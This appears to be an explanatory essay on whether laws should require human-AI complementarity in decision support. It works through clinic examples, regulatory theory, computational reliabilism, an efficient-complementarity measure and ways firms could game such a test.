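# Why requiring human-AI complementarity by law may backfire

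## What complementarity is and what a legal requirement would look like

Human-AI complementarity means that a person working with an AI system makes fewer errors than either would alone on the same cases. The idea comes from research on decision support, where software recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan with a program's findings on the screen, or a judge sees a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending before ruling on bail. Researchers call the person and the software together a human-AI team.

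A complementarity mandate would forbid hospitals, courts or employers from using an AI system for a serious decision unless the person and the system together outperform both the person alone and the system alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) advise regulators not to adopt such a mandate.

Economists use the word differently. They say AI complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. A tool could raise radiologists' wages and still leave every radiologist who uses it less accurate than the software alone, so a finding about complementarity in one sense does not show whether it exists in the other.

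### The definition

The term took hold after Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined experiments in which AI explanations had seemed to help people make better decisions. People did improve with the AI's help, but in every study in their table, the AI did better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with a program's help, while the program alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues argued that explanations should aim for "complementary performance", meaning a team more accurate than either of its members.

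Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, put the condition into a formula:

team loss < min(human loss, AI loss)

Loss is a measure of error, averaged over all the cases in a test. It can be the share of wrong answers for yes-or-no questions, or the average gap in dollars between the estimate and the sale price for house prices. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, and the inequality is strict, so the team has to beat whichever member does better alone, not just tie.

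The outcome is a yes or no that applies to one set of cases and one fixed procedure for consulting the AI. Ferrario and colleagues stress that nobody can compute it without knowing the right answers. It therefore assesses past decisions, and a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the software for a current patient.

Hemmer and colleagues name two reasons a human-AI team might outperform both the person and the AI working alone. The members may have different information. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical history, while a model may be given only the scan. They may also process the same information differently, because a model has learned fine statistical patterns from a huge number of examples, while a person reasons from experience of how bodies work. Either way, they err on different cases, so each has a chance to catch the other's mistakes. Most formal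 work assumes one person and one AI system, but *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) covers larger groups, which matter wherever two doctors read every scan.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans and must decide whether each one shows a tumour. The doctor alone gets 120 wrong, and the AI alone gets 100 wrong, including 40 that the doctor also gets wrong.

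| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 820 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 40 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 140 scans, the 60 that only the AI gets wrong and the 80 that only the doctor gets wrong. Since the answer is yes or no, one of them is right each time, and a team that always picked the right one would make only the 40 errors they share. In Hemmer and colleagues' terms, the team has a complementarity potential of 100 errors, which are all the errors made by the AI, the better member. Sixty of these are "inherent", because the doctor already has the right answer. The other 40 are "collaborative", because the team can remove them only by reaching an answer that neither member gave alone. That is easier when there are more than two options. In Hemmer and colleagues' example, a doctor suspects a malignant cancer, the AI finds no cancer, and by comparing their reasons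 they reach the correct diagnosis, a benign one.

If the doctor works with the AI and the team makes 85 errors, it passes, because 85 is below 100. If the team makes 110 errors, it fails, even though that is ten fewer than the doctor makes alone. This second result is human augmentation, which means that the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. Every result in Bansal and colleagues' table was augmentation without complementarity.

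A doctor can look better with the AI than without it and still have no idea when to trust it. Suppose the doctor keeps every answer on which the two agree and chooses a side in the 140 disagreements. Tossing a coin each time would produce, on average, 70 wrong choices on top of the 40 shared errors, the same total as the team with 110 errors. Always siding with the AI would give 100 errors, which only ties with the AI alone. To achieve complementarity, the doctor must choose the right answer in at least 81 of the 140 disagreements, one more than by always siding with the AI. The team with 85 errors chose correctly in 95. Complementarity, unlike augmentation alone, is evidence that a person's judgment adds something to the machine's.

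Augmentation can still be useful. If the law or the patients insist that a doctor decide, the alternative to the team that makes 110 errors may be the doctor working alone, who makes 120. A strict mandate would ban that team, and the clinic would then make ten more errors in every thousand scans.

### Three ways to regulate

A complementarity mandate is one of several kinds of rule a regulator could write for the same clinic. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that each rule regulates.

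- A technology-based rule intervenes when the firm acts, and prescribes a design or a method. For the clinic it might require the software to display its confidence beside every finding.
- A performance-based rule intervenes at the output. It fixes a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the means to the firm.
- A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. The firm has to identify its risks, write procedures to control them, monitor whether the procedures work and correct them when they don't.

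The standard example of the last kind is food safety. Inspectors in American meat plants used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does little against bacteria. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required each plant to work out where contamination can arise in its process, set limits at those points, check that they are met, and keep records that officials can inspect.

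Each kind of rule suits different conditions. According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescribing a technology works where firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because one good solution then suits them all. Prescribing a result works where the government can cheaply measure the social outcome it wants, or a proxy that closely follows it. Where firms differ and outcomes are hard to measure, requiring good management may be the best option left, although a firm can write an excellent plan and do little to carry it out.

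A performance rule depends heavily on how performance is measured. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a report on a workshop of academic researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, gives the example of a railway rule. The rule can require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or block the view, which is close to what the regulator wants but leaves room for argument. Or it can require that plants stay at least three feet from the track, which anyone with a tape measure can verify but is only a proxy for safety. The participants also distinguished harms that an agency can measure as they happen, such as smoke from a chimney, from rare disasters, where it has to rely on predictions.

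A precise measure can also be too narrow. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts how US regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults struggled with the caps too, and some left the bottles open, which put children at risk again. Regulators wanted fewer poisonings, but their standard tested only whether children could open the containers. It took years before a new standard required that adults be able to open them.

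The case against performance rules rests on examples, which don't show that these rules do worse than other kinds. The organisers of the 2002 workshop looked for systematic studies comparing them with the alternatives and found none. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the reasons for preferring performance rules as largely theoretical.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours management-based rules for AI because AI systems vary too much in design and use, and change too fast, for uniform performance tests. The paper makes an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks such as braking, where AI-assisted brakes can reasonably face the same test as any other car brakes. Sorting scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" looks more like braking than like a chatbot's open-ended work, so the paper's objection does not rule out a complementarity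 mandate for the clinic. The paper also suggests that a management-based rule could require a firm to test, before deployment, how serious its system's mistakes are compared with those of the existing human process. The firm would then have to find out how its human-AI team compares, but would not have to reach a particular score.

### What a mandate would have to specify

A complementarity mandate is a tightly specified performance rule. The number to beat is the lower of two error rates, which someone has to measure afresh for each system and each group of users, whereas an emissions limit can be one number for every factory. An enforceable rule would need much more than this one-line formula.

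A legal requirement would have to define the task, including what counts as an error and how much weight each kind of error gets. In the example above, a missed tumour and a false alarm counted equally, which few doctors would accept. A different weighting could reverse the result.

Then someone has to choose the test cases for the human, the AI and the team, and establish the right answers. Bansal and colleagues deliberately picked samples on which their AI was about as accurate as people, because a large gap between the two leaves little room for complementarity. That was sensible for an experiment on explanations, but in a compliance test, whoever picks the sample can strongly influence who passes.

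The rule must also name the users. A specialist and a trainee have different error rates and defer to software to different degrees, so a pass with one is weak evidence of a pass with the other. The rule must also specify whether the doctor sees the AI's finding at once or only after writing down a first opinion, and how much time the doctor has for each scan.

The law would also have to specify the baseline, because researchers disagree about it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, count a team as complementary when it does better than the AI alone. In the clinic this makes no difference, since the AI makes fewer errors than the doctor. But suppose the AI made 130 errors, the doctor 120 and the team 125. The team would count as complementary under Schoeffer and colleagues' definition but not under Hemmer and colleagues', and patients would be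 better off if the doctor worked alone.

The human baseline is hard to measure. In many workplaces people see the AI's advice from the start, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it. Asking for their opinion first creates that record, but people may then stick to their first opinion, and the test no longer reproduces how they normally work.

If the better member of a team makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the bare formula passes a team with 99 errors and fails one with 100. Chance alone can produce that gap, since a team with a true error rate of 10% will typically land nine or ten errors above or below 100 on a random draw of 1,000 cases. Ferrario and colleagues mention that a rule could tighten the definition by requiring a minimum improvement, or loosen it by letting a team pass when it equals its better member. Under the looser version, a team could still pass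 in the odd case where the AI makes no errors on the test, a result no team can strictly beat.

Finally, the rule would need a schedule for retesting. A pass applies to one version of the software used by particular people, and software updates, new kinds of patients and the users' growing experience can all invalidate it. One model for such a clause is in a memorandum that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in response to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, an order President Trump has since rescinded. According to Coglianese and Crum, the memorandum called for federal agencies to test their AI in real-world conditions at least once a year and after significant changes.

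The clinic's complete rule might allow radiologists to use the program only after a test on 1,000 scans that the regulator draws. A representative group of the radiologists would have to make at least 20 fewer errors with the program than the radiologists alone or the program alone, whichever makes fewer. The clinic would have to repeat the test every year and after every update. The team with 85 errors passes the bare formula but would fail this version by five errors.

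### Whether any such law exists

A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no law or bill that makes complementarity a condition for using an AI system. This result is provisional, because research papers are a poor guide to legislation and could easily omit a clause in a sectoral rule or pending bill.

Lawmakers have instead required human involvement without requiring a score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight, and US government memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for managing the risks of high-impact AI use in federal agencies. Both leave the technical means to whoever implements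 them, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out. No complementarity mandate is in force to study, so the claim that one would backfire is a prediction. Most of the evidence for or against it has to come from laboratory studies of human-AI teams and from rules that partly resemble such a mandate.

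## The 2026 argument against making complementarity a compliance target

Ferrario and colleagues value complementarity but advise against mandating it. They spend most of their paper on when a patient, a student or a judge has good reason to accept an answer that a person and an AI system reached together, and they count a record of complementarity as one part of such a reason. Their advice to regulators takes up a single paragraph near the end. It rests on four objections to the complementarity score and a theory of what should replace it.

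### Four objections to the score

Researchers can't yet explain well when complementarity should appear. Hemmer and colleagues explain it by differences in information and processing, but Ferrario and colleagues object that this leaves out how someone compares two answers, settles a disagreement and reaches one decision. The explanation applies equally to a doctor who picks one of the two answers and a doctor who works out a third. So a regulator who sees one hospital's team pass has little basis for predicting whether the next hospital's team will.

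A complementarity score is also available only after someone has established the right answers, and it can quickly become outdated. The existing definitions don't specify how long a team has to keep passing or after which changes its result should still count. Reliance on past performance alone would be a weak objection to a law, since we also license drivers based on a past test. The score is also laborious to collect. In addition to the software's answers and the correct ones, which are enough to test the software's accuracy, it requires the doctor's own answer, the final answer and a record of how the doctor used the program in between.

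The strongest objection to a law is that the complementarity score measures only relative accuracy. Suppose a doctor gets 400 of 1,000 scans wrong, a program gets 380 wrong, and together they get 350 wrong. They pass, although they are wrong on more than a third of the scans. A team at another clinic fails because it makes 12 errors when its program alone makes 10. Ferrario and colleagues point out that even very unskilled people using highly inaccurate systems can achieve complementarity, as long as they are less inaccurate together than either is alone.

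An overall score can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example, whose team made 85 errors, sees two groups of patients:

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 scans) | 85 | 70 | 45 |
| Group B (200 scans) | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| All patients | 120 | 100 | 85 |

The team passes by 15 errors, yet patients in group B would do better with either the doctor or the program alone. A team can also pass when constant checking exhausts the doctor or when nobody is sure who is responsible for a mistake, because neither problem shows up in an error count.

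Finally, the score doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much effort it takes. A team that makes one fewer error than its better member gets the same score as a team that makes fifty fewer, and the score is the same whether the gain takes two minutes of a doctor's time or an hour.

### The advice to regulators

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators and institutions not to make complementarity a compliance target, a measured result that a firm must reach to satisfy a rule. They argue that such a rule would encourage firms to optimise a "relative, binary metric" and would leave the reliability of the "socio-technical process" underspecified. That process consists of the software, people, training, workflow and supervision, and its reliability is how dependably it gives adequate results over time.

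The claim about optimisation is a prediction about how firms would behave. Under the bare formula, cutting the team's errors from 100 to 99 decides whether the clinic may use the program. Cutting them from 99 to 60 would spare 39 more patients a wrong result but would not change the clinic's legal position, so a firm that cared only about the rule would stop at 99. The prediction is a reasonable inference from the shape of the score, but the paper gives no example of a firm that behaved this way, and there may be none because no such law is in force.

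The worry about reliability applies in full only to a mandate that requires complementarity alone. A legislature could also require training, monitoring and incident reports, and those clauses would specify the rest of the arrangement. The paper doesn't discuss this combination. Its authors could still reply that firms would put their effort into the clause with a numerical target, but that reply relies on the prediction about optimisation.

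### Computational reliabilism

Ferrario and colleagues use a theory of justified belief to say what regulators should look at instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually a reliable process. The paper extends the idea to computer simulations and calls this computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers may accept a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even when nobody can follow every step of the calculation. This is attractive for AI because a doctor can't trace how a large neural network gets from the pixels of a scan to the word "tumour".

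Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) sorts the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicators". The first is technical performance, such as error rates, robustness when conditions change, and the track record of similar methods. The second is fit with the field's scientific standards, including whether the system measures something meaningful, using concepts that experts in the field would defend. The third is institutional and social practice, through which researchers, users and the public test a system, dispute its results and come to accept or reject it. Durán draws a comparison with a microscope, which scientists trust because of its optical design, the user's skill and a community able to judge what the user reports seeing.

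High accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a system's predictions. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently picked up a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that the result still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and can't be inferred from the distance between someone's eyes. If a police officer caught some of the network's mistakes, the pair might well achieve complementarity while still performing a worthless task.

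Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to the human-AI team. They treat the person and the software, working under a fixed procedure, as one process, and ask whether a third party such as a patient has reason to accept its output. They class complementarity as evidence of technical performance. A history of complementarity supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if either member had worked alone, and so that dividing the work between them helps. This evidence is stronger when the gains are large enough to matter, last, and don't depend on overloading the staff.

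Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, though. If a program makes no errors, no team can beat it, and a doctor who defers to it is still part of a reliable process. Complementarity isn't sufficient either, as the team that got 350 scans in 1,000 wrong shows. Pairing an untrained user with an excellent program may also produce occasional gains and still be unsafe.

The paper's forensic example is less contrived than that of a perfect machine. A laboratory compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with police interviews of suspects. Its speaker-recognition tool produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the recordings favour the same speaker over different speakers. The tool is reliable within tested limits for factors such as recording length, language and voice disguise. Clarice, a certified examiner, checks each recording's quality, looks for artefacts and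 documents her assessment for court. She is also consistently accurate. Within the tested limits, she and the tool usually agree, so together they perform only slightly better than the more accurate of the two would alone.

Each further round of checking takes Clarice's time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. This delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory therefore welcomes complementarity when it takes little extra work and doesn't pursue it otherwise. Judges have reason to accept its reports mainly because it keeps the tool within its tested limits, declines unsuitable recordings, has colleagues review the work, tests its examiners and tracks software versions. The paper gives no error rates for this laboratory, so the example shows how a process could be reliable with little complementarity, but not how often that happens.

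In another example from Ferrario and colleagues, Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that often makes mistakes. He demands its intermediate steps, tries edge cases and checks against textbooks, and the two regularly correct each other. Ferrario and colleagues see stable complementarity but rate the overall reliability as low, because nobody has validated the chatbot for the task and no institution backs it. Jack could comfortably pass a complementarity test, while Clarice's laboratory could fail any version that required a minimum margin, even though most people would rather rely on the laboratory's work in court.

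### Criticisms of the theory

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three difficulties. First, it is unclear how warrant passes from the supposed signs of reliability to the result, and which properties provide it. For example, it isn't obvious how a laboratory's good training programme makes a particular output more believable. Second, Alvarado holds that a computational system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, so external evidence can't stand in for them. Third, errors in an opaque system are themselves opaque.

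Ferrario and colleagues answer each briefly. On warrant, they require many kinds of evidence, presented so that others can contest it. On internal features, they accept that knowing how the system works can help, but treat this knowledge as one contribution among several, and often optional. On errors, they include monitoring, escalation and control of updates in the evidence for reliability, so that people can anticipate failures and act on them.

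The last answer is the most useful in practice, though monitoring can show that a program has started missing tumours without showing why. The answer about warrant is mostly to gather more evidence, which won't persuade a critic who doubts that such evidence transmits warrant at all.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, are friendlier critics who want to repair the theory. They argue that reliability depends on who is using the system. For example, a rescue robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer takes this as certain, while an operator who knows the system's limits looks again, so the same output can be part of a reliable or an unreliable process. Ferrario and colleagues account for this by assessing the team. Schmidt and Blatt also side partly with Alvarado. They want developers to give independent certifiers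 a "construction model" that lists the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers foresee, because certifiers need some idea of where errors could come from.

The larger gap for a regulator, which Durán concedes, is that the theory doesn't settle how much weight each kind of evidence should carry or what to do when two kinds conflict. Suppose one hospital has superb monitoring and mediocre error rates, and its neighbour has the reverse. A regulator can use computational reliabilism to find good questions to ask about both hospitals, but not to rank them. Ferrario and colleagues complain that a mandate would leave reliability underspecified, but their alternative only partly specifies it.

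However, the case against the mandate doesn't depend on accepting the whole theory of justified belief, because a team can get a third of its cases wrong and still pass the test.

### Putting a price on the gain

The most concrete proposal in the paper is a measure of "efficient complementarity", which addresses the objection about size and cost. It starts from the gross gain:

Δ = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_HAI

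L_H, L_AI and L_HAI are the losses of the human alone, the AI alone and the team, so Δ is how far the team beats its better member. The net gain subtracts the cost:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here c is the cost of the interaction, in minutes, staff hours or money. The institution chooses λ (lambda), the smallest improvement it will accept for each unit of cost. Complementarity is efficient when the net gain is above zero, that is, when Δ divided by c is greater than λ.

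The clinic's program makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans and its team makes 85, a gross gain of 15 errors. If working with the program adds 30 hours to the doctor's work over those scans, a little under two minutes each, the team avoids 0.5 errors per extra hour. If the clinic sets its exchange rate, λ, at 0.3 errors per hour, the cost term is 0.3 × 30 = 9 and the net gain is 6 errors, so the arrangement is worthwhile. If it sets λ at 0.6, the cost term is 18 and the net gain is −3, so the arrangement is not worthwhile. The same team performance can therefore pass or fail depending on the λ the clinic chooses.

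The answer also depends on which hours go into c. The team makes 15 fewer errors than the program alone, which uses none of the doctor's time. If the doctor needs 100 hours to read 1,000 scans with the program, the fair comparison is 15 fewer errors for 100 hours, or 0.15 per hour, which fails even at the lower λ. If the clinic must have a doctor in any case, the sensible alternative is the doctor alone, who makes 120 errors and needs 70 hours. The team then makes 35 fewer errors for 30 extra hours, or more than one per hour. Ferrario and colleagues require institutions to define the cost and its unit clearly, but their formula doesn't ensure that the gain and the cost are measured against the same alternative.

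They suggest three ways to choose λ. An institution can set a simple internal rule, such as adding a minute of expert review only if it cuts the loss by a stated amount. It can borrow from existing practice, as when a hospital starts from the sums that health economists consider worth paying for an extra year of healthy life. Or it can consult experts, affected people and oversight bodies, and write down the reasons for the result. Institutions may legitimately choose different values for the same task, so a claim of efficiency means little unless the institution also reports and defends its λ.

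Read literally, one remark in the paper suggests less human review where mistakes do the most harm. The paper's example of an institution with a high λ, meaning a heavy penalty on interaction, is a high-risk one such as a hospital. A higher λ makes it harder for interaction to count as worthwhile. When the clinic raised λ from 0.3 to 0.6, the formula no longer favored the team, and if the clinic had then let the program decide alone, 15 errors would have returned.

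That conclusion doesn't follow from the measure itself. If preventing an error is worth v dollars and an hour of a doctor's time costs w dollars, the extra work pays for itself when Δ/c is greater than w/v, so λ should equal w/v. If an hour costs $150 and preventing an error is worth $500, λ is 0.3. Scarce staff raise λ, to 0.6 if the hour costs $300. More serious errors lower it, to 0.03 if preventing one is worth $5,000 and the hour still costs $150. Hospitals have both scarce experts and serious errors, and which matters more will vary by department. A high λ makes sense where an hour of double-checking takes a radiologist away from a patient who needs the time more.

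λ also can't be used to determine whether the process is good enough without the extra review. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes, so that a medical diagnosis needs a much higher rate of correct beliefs than a trivial matter does. Philosophers dispute whether practical stakes can affect what counts as knowledge, but a hospital can adopt the higher standard without resolving that dispute. It would then skip a costly extra review only where the process already met the standard without it. Ferrario and colleagues similarly recommend stronger oversight and tighter limits on where people use the system when the gains are small or fragile.

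### The checklist and the continuing duties

In place of a pass mark, Ferrario and colleagues propose a minimal reporting checklist with 14 entries, which the designers of a system would fill in as a condition of putting it to use. For the clinic, it would record:

- which scans the program is meant for, and what should make the doctor stop using it or call a colleague
- how the doctor consults the program, and what happens when they disagree
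- who may use it, what training they have had and how the clinic checks their competence
- the error rates of the doctor, the program and the team, with a breakdown by patient group
- whether there is complementarity, how large and stable the gain is, what it costs, and how the clinic chose λ
- why the labels and the chosen standard of fairness suit the medical purpose
- how the clinic handles uncertain findings, software updates, incidents and audits, and who is responsible for each.

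The paper favours regulatory duties that continue after approval. In high-stakes settings, these include monitoring systems, reporting incidents, documenting updates, retesting when set triggers occur and maintaining users' skills. If the clinic's program were updated, for instance, the clinic would have to record what had changed, tell the doctors and check whether the old error rates still held. The authors see a similar approach in the EU AI Act's provisions on monitoring and documentation. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is management-based regulation, so a clinic could keep thorough records without changing its practice.

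The checklist could also become the target it is meant to replace. Few patients can weigh 14 entries about a radiology program, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users and affected people have to rely on certifiers to do so. A certifier has to approve or refuse the system. One entry records whether the net gain is above zero, which is already a yes or a no and is far easier to compare across products than a description of staff training. If buyers, insurers or certifiers began rejecting systems with a "no", clinics would in effect face a complementarity mandate. Clinics would also set the exchange rate, λ, themselves, so the clinic that avoids half an error per extra hour could report a positive result by picking any λ below 0.5.

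The paper has a partial defence, because institutions must publish λ along with the method behind it and a schedule for revisiting it, so anyone who looked could at least see an implausibly low value. Yet the paper also tells designers to "target and report efficient complementarity explicitly", while warning them not to optimise for complementarity alone. Designers can consistently be advised to pursue a target that regulators shouldn't require if the harm comes from legal penalties and not from pursuing the target. The paper doesn't argue for that distinction, and a clinic that loses a contract over a poor entry may feel much the same pressure as one that loses a licence.

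### Whether a better target would escape the objections

A careful legislature could write a much better rule than the bare complementarity formula. It might require a minimum net gain in every patient group, calculated at an exchange rate that the regulator sets and tested again each year. This would remove the objection about size and cost, using the paper's own measure.

It would also mostly answer the complaint about hidden subgroups, but the results would be noisier. The clinic has only 200 scans from group B. A program with a true error rate of 15% would typically make 25 to 35 errors on those scans, so chance could easily decide whether a team passed by a small margin. If the rule protected more groups, more good teams would fail in at least one of them by bad luck.

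Ferrario and colleagues remark that replacing the yes-or-no score with a continuous one would not affect their core argument. This is right about justified belief, because a graded score is still relative and still needs the correct answers. But the change would matter for regulation. Their stated reason against a mandate is that firms would optimise a relative and binary metric, and a graded score is not binary. If the regulator charged lower fees for larger gains, the clinic would have a reason to keep improving after its 99th error, although any fixed pass mark would make the result binary again.

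A graded measure also leaves open what to compare the team with. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a follow-up by Ferrario alone, uses a graded measure with a stricter baseline. It takes the better of the members' answers on each case and then averages, instead of using the member with fewer errors overall. In the clinic, the doctor and the program are both wrong on only 40 scans, so the baseline drops from 100 errors to 40. The team with 85 errors scores +15 on the usual measure and −45 on the stricter one. The follow-up proves that a team which always chooses one of its members' answers can never beat the stricter baseline. Two regulators could therefore both set a graded complementarity target for high-stakes decisions, but the one using the stricter baseline would rule out every such team, while the one using the usual baseline would admit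 many of them.

The hardest objection to fix is that complementarity is a relative measure. A team could satisfy the improved rule in every patient group and still be wrong a third of the time. The obvious fix is a ceiling, such as no more than 90 errors per 1,000 scans. But then the ceiling protects the patients, and it is hard to see what the complementarity clause adds beyond showing that the doctor's involvement improves on the program. That is worth knowing when a hospital decides how to spend its doctors' time. As a condition of use, however, the clause would also forbid a team that makes 12 errors per 1,000 scans if the program alone makes 10, even though 12 is far below the ceiling.

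Two of the objections would be weaker but would still apply. Yearly tests limit how stale a score can get, although an update the day after a test could leave the score out of date for most of a year. The lack of a theory matters less if every hospital has to test its own team, because nobody then has to predict one hospital's result from another's. The prediction about optimisation would still hold after all of these changes, because firms would still try to raise whatever score their approval depended on. The damage would depend on how far a firm can raise the score without making better decisions.

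## How a firm could pass the test without making better decisions

With no complementarity mandate in force, its incentives have to be derived from the formula with invented numbers. Take two systems, each tested on 1,000 cases of similar difficulty:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 errors | 180 | 150 | passes |
| System B | 200 errors | 40 | 50 | fails |

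The mandate would allow system A and ban system B, even though B's team makes a third as many errors as A's. The test detects a real problem with B, whose doctors add ten errors to those the program would make by itself. A defender could argue that B deserves to fail for this, but a ban would send its doctors back to working alone, where they would make 200 errors.

When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the team passes only if the doctor corrects more of the AI's errors than he or she introduces by overriding right answers. System A's doctors might correct 90 errors and introduce 60, while B's might correct 20 and introduce 30, so A's teams would pass and B's would fail. As a program improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. No team can beat a perfect program, because it leaves no errors to correct. A program that makes four errors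 in 1,000 cases is almost as hard to beat. If the doctor catches all four but wrongly overrides one in 200 of the 996 right answers, the team makes about five errors and fails.

Complementarity can be impossible even when the AI is far from perfect. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into "regimes", kinds of case on which the person and the AI each have a steady error rate. They assume that the team's error rate on each kind lies between the person's and the AI's. If the AI is at least as accurate as the person on every kind, relying on the person can't bring the team's average error rate below the AI's, so complementarity is impossible.

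Replacing the complementarity test with a limit on errors would fix the comparison between A and B. With a limit of 60 errors per 1,000 cases, B would pass and A would fail. But the right limit is hard to choose, because 60 errors may be poor for routine screening and excellent for a clinic that sees only difficult scans. B's doctors would also have less reason to find out why they keep changing right answers to wrong ones.

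### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Complementarity is decent evidence of a person's judgment in a laboratory study. Under a mandate, however, a firm would have to show complementarity to be allowed to use its product, and some ways of showing it have nothing to do with judgment.

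*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the real goal. The strong form is more likely when very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are fairly common.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the measure gets worse at ranking the top scorers but the goal keeps improving. In their simplest case, the goal and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal both follow bell curves. If the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the discrepancy, about three quarters of a very high score comes from the goal.

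So a mandate would still tend to select better teams if a team's score differed from its true quality only through ordinary sampling error, but it might not if firms could create a large gap between the two whenever they needed one. However, these theorems describe extreme optimisation, and a firm facing a pass mark only has to reach it.

### Lowering the baseline

A team passes only if it beats the better of its two members, so a firm that wants an easier test has to weaken that member. Suppose the vendor of system B replaces its program, the better member, with a cheaper one that makes 90 errors, and the team then makes 80. System B now passes, but its patients suffer 30 more errors than before.

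The test also discourages upgrades, for the same reason. If the vendor improved system A until it performed like B, the team using it would make 100 fewer errors, but A would lose its approval.

Extending an example from Donahue and colleagues shows this more precisely. A doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On half the patients, the doctor is off by 1.15 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.2. On the other half, the doctor is off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If the doctor relies mostly on whichever of the two is more accurate for each kind of patient, the average error falls to 0.45, which is lower than the doctor's error alone (0.75) or the algorithm's (0.5).

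Now suppose the developer fixes the algorithm's weak spot, so that it is off by 0.2 on everyone. If the doctor's habits don't change, the team's average error falls to about 0.38. Patients are better off, but the team now fails the test, because the algorithm's error alone is only 0.2. Even a doctor who learned to defer to the algorithm completely would only match it. A firm that wanted approval would have a reason not to fix the weak spot.

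A vendor could also weaken the baseline without making the product worse. Software that assists doctors may work best when it flags anything suspicious and leaves the doctor to dismiss the false alarms. The program alone might make 120 errors at that setting but only 40 at another. If the rule didn't specify the setting, the vendor could compare the doctor and program together against 120 errors instead of 40.

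When the doctor outperforms the AI, the firm would need worse human results to pass, for example by testing doctors who are hurried or less practised. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions affect people's accuracy on questions about images. People got 66.9% right in the hardest condition, where they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and learned the question only afterwards. They got 81.0% right when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first condition and only six did in the second. A firm could hardly produce a gap that large, because no radiologist reads a scan in 80 milliseconds, but under the bare formula one error can decide the result.

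Weak baselines are common even where no law rewards them. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on image-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human testers. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) lists clinical machine-learning studies that omit strong baselines or have no baseline. A regulator who saw a weak baseline would therefore find it hard to tell whether the firm had chosen it to pass the test or had just followed common practice.

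The rule could make the test harder to game by requiring the program's most accurate version and setting, and experienced doctors with their usual time and information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, already asks developers to state how much time and what resources their human testers had. It warns that a poorly run human test gives an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers have little reason to want that result, but under a complementarity mandate a low human baseline could help them. Strict testing conditions also wouldn't stop a vendor from holding back a better model the regulator didn't know about.

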